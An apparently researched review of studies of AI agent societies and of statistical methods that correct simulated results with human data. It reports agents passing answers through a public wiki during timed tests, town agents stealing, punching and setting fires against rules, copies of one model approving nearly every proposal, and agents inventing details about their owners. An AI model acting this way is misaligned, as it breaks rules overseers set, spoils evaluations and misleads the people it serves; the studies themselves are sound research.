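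Other measures show a similar pattern. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4% of authors never returned to a thread they had started, whereas authors on Reddit take part in roughly 30% to 40% of theirs. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. Yet the average distance between two agents in his reply network was 2.91 steps, slightly shorter than on Facebook in the early 2010s. A handful of accounts that reply to everybody can produce such short distances, so they are weak evidence that agents are having conversations.

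Estimates of reciprocity, or how often a reply in one direction is matched by one in the other, are all low but differ a lot. Holtz puts it at 19.7%, Feng and colleagues at 2.9% and Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Holtz's figure is higher partly because he counts links, whereas Feng and colleagues count pairs of agents. His network has 70,145 one-way links among 63,246 pairs, so 6,899 pairs, or 10.9%, replied in both directions. The rest of the difference probably reflects what happened after his data end. Ning Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in his sample, and an account that comments on thousands of posts creates thousands of links that nobody returns.

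The evidence about larger groups is less clear. Hou and Ji compared the network with versions in which every agent kept its number of links but had random partners. The observed network had fewer connected groups of three than these versions, which they take as a departure from human networks. But it also had more clustering, meaning that two contacts of the same agent were more often linked to each other. These results are hard to reconcile, and the count of groups of three comes from a sample of 5,000 agents, so the low reciprocity is the safer finding.

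### Do agents learn from one another?

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that community feedback has almost no effect on agents.

Feng and colleagues located each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share was about 60% for the most popular agents and about 35% for agents of middling popularity. If the most upvoted post came at a random point, about half of an agent's posts would follow it, so the middling agents posted less after their success. The popular agents may have become popular partly because they kept posting. Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less like their own self-descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. But the similarity between posts and self-descriptions was falling anyway, from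 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh. On February 9, agents also published 356,389 posts that were only commands for trading a token. An agent that joined in would have drifted from its self-description even if nobody had upvoted it.

Li and colleagues used a better control to test whether votes change what agents write. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten became more like the posts with the most votes and less like those with the fewest. They then shuffled the votes and repeated the calculation. The real votes predicted the agents' next posts no better than the shuffled ones. In a second test, commenting on a post did not make an agent's next 20 posts more similar to it than to a random post from the same day. Upvotes could still make some agents post more often, since the vote test measured only what they wrote.

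Feng and colleagues' evidence for social norms is also weak. They found 886 posts discussing the token spam in communities unrelated to it, of which 305 were complaints. The complaints show that some agents objected, but not that objecting changed anything. They also found recognizable types of post in 69% of the larger communities, but agents can share a template without enforcing it on each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions.

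Zerhoudi and colleagues give the most convincing account of what does change agents' behavior. Using archived copies of the site's instruction files, they identified six changes to the instructions during the 40 days. Limits on posting took effect at once. Agents ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until the site made it a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist in early March halved the number of daily posts. Much of what looks like the social character of AI agents may therefore come from a text file that the site's operators can edit. The social media company would write its own file, so it can't assume that its agents would ignore one another too.

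### Separating agents from their owners

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion with crustacean symbols and called humanity obsolete. But security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, and that a flaw let anyone post as any agent.

Ning Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner can tell it to post at any moment. For each agent, he calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts divided by their average. He classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for this analysis.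 Of these, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were in between.

The first figure is probably too low, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it checks the site. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, and nobody interferes, the coefficient of variation is

$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71 and falls in the unclassified middle. Only agents that post at more than three quarters of their checks score below 0.5. The method can also attribute human-written posts to an agent, since a person can write promotional text and have software publish it every four hours.

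Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours after the security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, which provided an accidental test of Li's classification. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is what we would expect if agents with irregular timing have attentive owners, but the shutdown itself may explain some of the difference. An agent with 30 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.3 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation leaves out the long interval. Promotional wording and the characteristics of owners' accounts showed no relationship with timing. Li takes this to mean that they capture different kinds of human influence, but it also means that they don't corroborate his classification.

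The method is still good enough to change how one should read the other studies. Of six viral phenomena that Li traced, none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, and the site's design had encouraged a fifth. These episodes are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. The finding of weak exchange between agents is better supported, because it also holds among the agents Li considers autonomous, whose reciprocity was about a twenty-third of that in human networks. The finding that agents respond to rewards is more doubtful, since an owner who sees a post succeed may tell the agent to write more.

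De Marzo and colleagues argue that Moltbook had too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. That is surely right for most comments, but a single instruction from an agent's owner can affect thousands of them. De Marzo and colleagues also removed posts that spam bots had flooded. These made up 0.8% of posts but contained about half of the stored comments. Hou and Ji's description of Moltbook as a hybrid human–AI system seems the fairest.

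### Copying what is on the page

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed research questions discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and they used it to pass one another answers. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reconstructed what each agent could see before it wrote.

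On the wiki, a few pages attracted dozens of writers and most attracted very few, the same heavy-tailed pattern as on Moltbook. Recency explained this better than the common explanation that popular things attract people because they are popular. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one that filled ten lines of the list of recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one that filled a single line. Among equally visible pages, the number of past writers made much less difference. In a simulation where newcomers either created a page or picked a random line from the last 100 edits, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 writers, compared with 3.1% on the wiki. The simulated newcomers had no preference for good or popular pages, but every edit moved a page back to the top of the list, where others found it.

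The agents also copied one another's wording. If ρ is the share of uses on a page that take form A, such as "R4" rather than "#4" for the fourth question, the probability that a newcomer also writes A is

$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho$$

Here μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities that an agent writes each form out of habit, regardless of what the page contains. Habit had little effect on terms invented on the wiki and more on choices like capitalization. An agent that could see only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, while one that could see only "confirmed" wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. The researchers know what text was available to each agent, but not which parts it read.

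This copying is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that Moltbook agents don't influence one another, because the wiki study measures what an agent writes with the page in view, while the Moltbook study measures what it writes over its next 20 posts. An agent can copy the text in its prompt almost perfectly and return to its old habits once that text is gone. People copy too, and the researchers' model for usernames, in which newcomers mostly reuse pieces of recent names, also fits the turnover of baby names, although people remember the names that went out of fashion.

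Keeping records doesn't help if agents don't consult them. Li and colleagues asked Moltbook's agents to name influential users and got inconsistent answers, some of which referred to things that didn't exist. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes another long-running group of agents that write down lessons and later rediscover them, even though they can search their own history.

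Agents can also copy indiscriminately. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that language-model agents copied more than people did in a laboratory task where networked players search a map for the best spot. How much an agent copied was only weakly correlated with how much it earned (0.25), compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two kinds of rule-based agent that learned from results. Someone might be able to mislead a population of such language-model agents just by posting first.

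### Five towns that differed only in their models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, compared models by running five copies of a virtual town for 15 days. Four towns ran on one model each and the fifth on a mixture. Each town had ten agents, the same rules and more than 120 tools. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools that let them do all three. Agents lost energy over time and died if it ran out. According to *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, they bought energy with credits that went every two days to the three residents with the most votes.

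The crime counts in the table are from Huxiu, and Euronews (2026) gives matching figures for the four single-model towns.

| Model | Punches, thefts and arson | Alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| All four | 352 | 3 |

Crime and survival were largely unrelated. Gemini's ten agents committed about 4.6 crimes each per day, and all survived. Grok's agents committed at least about as many per day until they died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but all died because they didn't do what was needed to stay alive. Ranking the models by crime alone would have put GPT-5-mini second-best.

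In Claude's apparently successful town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favor. Akkil and colleagues treat approval rates above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, although they add that the number of votes suggests real engagement. The result is a useful warning for a company that plans to have several copies of one model check each other's decisions, because the copies may approve nearly everything.

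Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and present one representative run. They say that details varied but the overall pattern did not, so the ranking deserves more trust than the exact counts. The study compares particular models rather than companies, and three of the four were their makers' faster or smaller versions.

In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the creators suggest that agents begin to test boundaries over long periods. The towns only partly support this, because Grok's agents were fighting almost from the start and Claude's broke no laws in 15 days.

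The mixed town is the most informative. If each agent's behavior depended only on its model, crime there would be a weighted average of crime in the other towns:

$$C_{\text{mixed}} = \sum_m s_m C_m$$

where *s* is each model's share of the residents and *C* the number of crimes in its own town. With equal shares this gives 217, but the mixed town had 352. Ten residents can't divide equally among four models, and chance may account for some of the difference, so the numbers alone prove little. The change in individual behavior is more telling. Huxiu reports that agents running on Claude stole and made threats in the mixed town. One stole twice from an agent that had set fire to its home and the library.

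Akkil and colleagues conclude that how well an agent behaves depends partly on the agents around it. The other agents may have provoked the Claude agents without changing their underlying dispositions. A model that retaliates when attacked will commit no crimes in a town where nobody attacks, and the all-Claude town doesn't show how its residents would have responded to an arson. Similarly, frontier models that priced an asset correctly when trading with copies of themselves joined in bubbles that other traders started in mixed markets.

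### Agents with owners in a California village

The town's agents had no owners, but in June 2026 residents of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California, received personal agents. Edge Esmeralda (2026) announced the project as a test of whether such agents could help a real community deliberate, coordinate and govern itself. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* is the organizers' account of the result.

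Residents used 239 agents, which recommended events, signed their owners up for them and negotiated introductions with other agents. The matching system identified 9,688 possible connections and presented 572 to residents. In 147 cases, both people accepted and began to chat. In these cases, the agents negotiated for a median of 4.9 seconds, but a median of 20 hours passed between the discovery of a match and both people agreeing to it. A simulation that ended when the agents agreed would have missed nearly all of that delay and every refusal by a person.

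Residents created 82 AI personas, which judged proposals and divided $10,000 among projects including a sauna and filament for 3D printers. The personas' owners did not confirm the final allocation. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, and another corrected a vote. This is too little evidence to say how well the personas represented people.

The failures are at least as instructive. Some agents invented personal details about their owners. Together, the agents used up a shared supply of computing credits, and residents had more promising introductions than they could follow up. One resident received messages from four or five people after a single talk. A few hundred agents can leave everybody too busy even when each is doing its job by finding its owner a good match, and tests of one assistant at a time can't reveal this problem.

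Nobody knows whether the agents improved village life. The residents were unusually interested in technology and lived near one another for up to a month, so many of the 147 pairs might have met anyway. Cosmos Institute plans to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture. It also wants to find out whether the introductions lead to useful relationships, since the fact that two people started a chat does not show that they do.

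### What could carry over to later models

Results that depend on a particular model's behavioral tendencies are the least likely to hold for later models. Even two models from the same company can differ widely. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always contributed, while its o1 contributed in only a fifth of trials. The 683 crimes in Gemini's town are therefore a weak basis for predicting what another Gemini model would do. To find out whether the differences between towns persist, researchers would have to rerun the towns with each model's successors, publish every run and check whether the towns still rank in the same order.

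Moltbook offers some evidence about which patterns last. De Marzo and colleagues compared posts from seven months and found that attention declined in nearly the same way in each month and that the unusual relationship between upvotes and comments persisted. Owners presumably changed models during that time, although the data don't show which model each agent used. Other patterns from the launch faded, including the exact shape of the distribution of comments. A researcher who had studied only the first weeks couldn't have known which patterns would last.

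Low reciprocity may have lasted because of the agents' checklist rather than their models. If the checklist rewards new comments over replies, agents running a better model will follow it just as faithfully. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups of agents on the same model a checklist with an extra step, such as answering anyone who has replied to them. If reciprocity rises to human levels, the checklist explains the original finding, which won't carry over to platforms with different checklists.

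The copying on the wiki is more likely to carry over to other agents that lack lasting memory, because they can learn a local convention only from the text they can see. How closely they copy could still vary. Researchers could show new agents pages with different proportions of two invented terms and measure how often they use each term, testing several generations of models with and without memory. Similar results across generations would justify expecting the same from the next one. If agents with memory copied less, the wiki would be a poor guide to personal assistants that work for the same owner for years.

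The credit shortage in California is even more likely to recur, because it resulted from how the credits were shared. When 239 agents draw on one supply, an owner gets the full benefit of each request and bears about 1/239 of the cost. A more capable agent may find even more uses for the credits. Individual limits should prevent the problem whichever model the agents use, and an organizer could test this by setting limits for half of the groups.

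The social media company should simulate mixtures of models, including some that behave badly, rather than only one current model, because a few aggressive agents might matter more than the average one. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of the comments on hostile Moltbook posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. The company should write down its forecast of hostility before admitting a small number of real agents. It could then repeat the forecast, without adjusting the simulation, when those agents' makers replace their models. A simulation that predicts hostility correctly across several such replacements would be much better evidence about the next replacement than one that perfectly matches today's agents.

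## Correcting simulated results with human data

Researchers can still learn about people from an inaccurate simulation if they measure its errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two strategies. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a model reproduced some human results and then trust it on new questions. In statistical calibration, they put the new question to both the simulation and a smaller number of people, then use the human answers to correct the simulated result. This changes the estimate without changing the agents, unlike tuning a simulation until its output fits human data.

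### Why earlier matches don't guarantee the next one

Suppose the social media company's agents have matched people in 20 published experiments. This is good evidence about a 21st only if the 20 are a fair sample of the kind of experiment the company has in mind. They are not a fair sample if the model's training data include the 20 but not the new one. Researchers can rarely check this because the makers of the largest models seldom publish their training data.

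The new experiment may also be on a topic where the model is less accurate. Hullman and colleagues report that the share of main effects a model reproduced in Cui and colleagues' replications fell from 77% to 42% when the original study dealt with a sensitive topic such as race or gender. Someone who had checked the model only on other topics would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on these.

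Even accurate predictions can mislead if their errors differ between the conditions a researcher compares. Suppose real hostility is 40 points with the current feed and 37 with a chronological one, and the simulated values are 41 and 36. Each prediction is off by only one point, and the errors average to zero, but the simulated reduction is five points instead of three. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

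Researchers can get a guarantee about a simulation's average error on a limited set of questions, using an approach that Hullman and colleagues credit to Manning and Horton. They might list 120 public goods games that differ in group size and starting money, draw 30 at random, have people play them and measure how far off the simulation is. Because the draw was random, the average error in the 30 games is an unbiased estimate for all 120, even if the model has memorized some of them. The researchers must choose their prompts using other games. The guarantee covers only the average game on the list, so it doesn't extend to a real workplace.

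### The prediction-powered estimate

Statistical calibration does not assume that the model is accurate. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose the company wants to know what share of its users would switch to a chronological feed if it offered one. It simulates 10,000 users, and the model gives each a probability of switching. It also offers the choice to 200 real users and has the model predict what each of them will do. The estimate is

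$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average prediction for the *N* simulated users. The second is the average prediction error for the *n* real users, where *y* is 1 if a user switches and 0 otherwise, and *f* is the prediction for that user.

The simulated users average 0.60. Among the 200 real users, the average choice is 0.50 and the average prediction is 0.58, so the model is 0.08 too high. The corrected estimate is

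$$0.60 + (0.50 - 0.58) = 0.52$$

This also adjusts the human average of 0.50. The model's average prediction was slightly lower for the 200 real users than for the 10,000 simulated ones, which suggests that the sample happens to contain a few too many people who would keep the old feed.

The gain in precision depends on how much the answers vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the human answers, 0.3 for the simulated ones and 0.4 for the difference between a person's answer and the prediction. The variance of the corrected estimate is then

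$$\frac{0.3^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.4^2}{200} = 0.000809$$

The variance of a plain average of 200 human answers is 0.5² / 200, or 0.00125. To match the corrected estimate's variance of 0.000809 with people alone, the company would need 0.25 / 0.000809, or about 309 people. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so an unlimited number of simulated users would raise that equivalent sample only to about 312.

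These results assume that the 200 users are a random sample of the population that the simulated users represent, or that the researchers know how to reweight them. If only enthusiasts volunteer, the correction will make the simulation match the enthusiasts. The users must also decide independently of one another. The same model and prompt must produce both sets of predictions, and the model must not have been fitted to those 200 people, because its errors on them would then understate its errors on everyone else. Even if these assumptions hold, the method is right only on average over many samples, and a single estimate can be well off.

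### How many participants it saves

If the predictions in the example had a correlation of only 0.2 with people's choices, the basic estimate would be worse than no correction at all, and the 200 people would be worth about 177. Researchers therefore usually give the predictions a weight λ, which they estimate from the data:

$$\bar y + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde f} - \bar f)$$

A weight of 0 leaves out the model's predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the basic estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the best weight, combined with many predictions, reduces the number of participants needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and answers.

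| Correlation | Participants saved | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 0.35 | 12% | 228 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 312 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |

This correlation is across people who answer the same question, whereas the one on which GPT-4 did so well was across experiments. Suppose a model predicts the average response to each feed exactly but makes the same prediction for every user who sees that feed. The two averages of its predictions are then identical and cancel, which leaves only the human average, so the model's accuracy about averages contributes nothing. The method helps more when a model can predict how people differ from one another, which digital twins did poorly. Their average correlation of 0.20 with the people they represented would reduce the number of participants needed by about 4%.

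Measured reductions in the amount of human data needed have been small. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions alone. A researcher could have matched the precision of the original 10,000 with about 11% fewer human decisions. Hullman and colleagues also cite *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which reports gains in effective sample size of at most 14% on two large social surveys.

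Better models should further reduce the number of human participants a study needs, but only up to a limit, because people answer the same question inconsistently. In the repeated questions that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, lasting differences between people made up about 61% of the variation. Even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's lasting opinions could therefore reduce the number of participants needed for such questions by only about 61%.

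Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has recruited enough people to measure the model's error would be just as satisfied with those people's answers alone. The researcher probably would be if the saving were 11% on a cheap online survey. In a health trial where each patient costs thousands of dollars, the saving could easily justify the extra work.

### Mixing people and predictions in a randomized experiment

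Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend the method to randomized experiments in which researchers observe outcomes for some participants and have predictions for all. Under stated design conditions, their estimates of the average treatment effect are unbiased even in small samples. One of them uses two predictions for each simulated participant, $f^{(1)}$ with the treatment and $f^{(0)}$ without it:

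$$\overline{f^{(1)} - f^{(0)}} \;+\; \overline{\left(y - f^{(1)}\right)}_{\text{treated}} \;-\; \overline{\left(y - f^{(0)}\right)}_{\text{untreated}}$$

The first term averages over simulated participants, and the other two correct that average with data from real participants. A user who is hostile under any feed gets a high prediction for each feed. Subtracting one prediction from the other removes this general hostility, so the simulated part of the estimate varies less.

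Their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), gives an example with a $5,000 budget, in which each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.0595. Recruiting 970 people and simulating 7,500 more lowers it to 0.0431, which would take about 1,900 people without simulation. But the guide uses invented data, in which predictions and outcomes have correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77, so this saving was not measured in a real study.

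The invented data also break the guide's rule that predictions must not use the actual outcomes. The code creates each prediction by adding noise to a fraction of the person's outcome, which already reflects whether they received the treatment. The true effect is 0.3, but with these predictions the formula gives about 0.135 however large the sample, because the simulated term averages 0.015, the correction for treated people averages 0.12 and the correction for untreated people averages 0. The guide's own run gave 0.145. The company could make the same mistake by describing users to the model with posts they wrote after receiving the new feed. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) therefore tells researchers to generate predictions only from information that predates the treatment.

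The same paper includes a test on a technology platform, where predictions based on users' earlier activity added little beyond the earlier value of the outcome. The company may well find the same, because the number of hostile posts a user made last month, which can be counted without a language model, is probably a good predictor of next month's number.

### When one observation is a whole group

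The company built an agent society to learn how hostile a whole community becomes. For that question, each run and each real community counts as one observation, whatever its size. To correct the simulation, a researcher has to pair each human group with a run that has similar members, ties and rules, and compare their outcomes.

Treating members of the same group as independent would exaggerate the precision, as it does with agents. If hostility correlates at 0.3 between members of the same group, 200 people in ten chat groups of 20 provide only about as much information as 30 independent people.

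Comparable human groups are also scarce. A survey company can recruit 200 people in an afternoon, but finding 200 communities that will each spend a month with a new feed is much harder, and a country has only one electorate. With a single human group, a researcher can calculate a correction but cannot tell how uncertain it is.

A small number of groups also makes it hard to choose the weight λ. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when the weighted estimate is more precise than human data alone. For normally distributed data with *n* human observations, the correlation has to exceed

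$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The required correlation is 0.07 for 200 observations, 0.24 for 20 and 0.35 for ten. Another version of the method estimates the weight and the average on separate halves of the data, which avoids some bias but requires a correlation of 0.58 with ten observations. Mani and colleagues also tested the simpler version on protein data. With 20 observations, its confidence intervals were too narrow and contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the correlation was 0.81. A researcher with ten communities may therefore get better results by ignoring the simulation.

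Chance can keep the correlation low even if the simulation is right. Suppose every community has a 50% chance of a flame war, depending on who logs on first, and a perfect simulation gives the same 50%. The simulated flame wars will match the real ones only by chance, so the correlation is zero and the simulation doesn't reduce the number of human groups needed. Averaging many runs for each community helps only if some communities are more prone to flame wars than others.

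### Getting human evidence about groups

Small groups are the cheapest source of human data. A researcher could have 40 groups of eight people argue on a test forum for an hour, with half the groups using a chronological feed, and run a matching simulation for each group. This would give 40 separate outcomes, which is enough to detect a large error in the simulation. But strangers who meet for an hour have no old quarrels, and they can't leave for another platform.

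The company could also experiment with whole communities on its own site. Switching individual users would muddle the comparison, since users with the old feed would still read replies from users with the new one. Suppose it has 600 communities and switches 12 of them, chosen at random, for a month. Compared with communities that keep the old feed, hostility in the 12 falls by 5 points, where the simulation predicted 9. For all 600 communities, the simulation predicts an average fall of 10 points. The corrected estimate is

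$$10 + (5 - 9) = 6$$

If the gap between actual and predicted falls in hostility has a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 8.5 points. The interval is wide, but it excludes the original estimate of 10 points. It is also entirely above 3 points, so if the new feed must reduce hostility by at least that much to be worth its cost, the company can conclude that it does so in the first month.

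Researchers may be able to use a natural experiment when nobody will run a controlled one. A platform might introduce a new feed in one country months before another, or a fault might restore chronological order for a week. Researchers can compare the change in hostility among affected users with the change among other users over the same period, then check whether a simulation predicts the difference. The comparison fails if the timing was related to hostility, for instance if the platform changed its feed because of a riot. It also provides only one or a few observations, all of changes that have already happened.

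Researchers have far more human data on some parts of a simulation, such as how often users reply to a hostile comment. In the earlier example, hostility grew only if more than 5% of the users who saw a hostile comment replied with hostility. Researchers would need about 60,000 observations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 5.25% from 5%. A large platform has that many in its logs, at least for the current feed, but a laboratory does not.

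Simulations could help researchers decide which group experiments are worth the expense, but statistical significance among agents is a poor guide. Hullman and colleagues report that models in Cui and colleagues' study reproduced up to 81% of published main effects and produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where human studies had found none. Suppose ten of 100 possible reforms work. A model with both rates would show significant effects for about eight of the ten and about 75 of the 90 that don't work, so choosing from the reforms with significant effects would be no better than choosing at random. Ranking the reforms by predicted effect may work better, though Hullman and colleagues expect such rankings to be coarser than they look. They suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations to choose experiments when they publish the human results.

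Researchers should register the simulation's prediction before the human data arrive. The registration should fix the model version, the prompts and the number of runs, and give a predicted effect with a range. This prevents researchers from trying prompts until one fits the result, and it ensures that the result wasn't in the model's training data. One correct prediction is still weak evidence. If almost every reform reduces hostility a little, a prediction that hostility will fall is nearly always right. The simulation should therefore have to predict more accurately than a simple baseline, such as the average effect of earlier reforms. Researchers should also check its ranges. If they register ten 80% ranges and five or fewer contain the human result, the ranges are probably too narrow, because accurate ranges would contain so few results only about 3% of the time.
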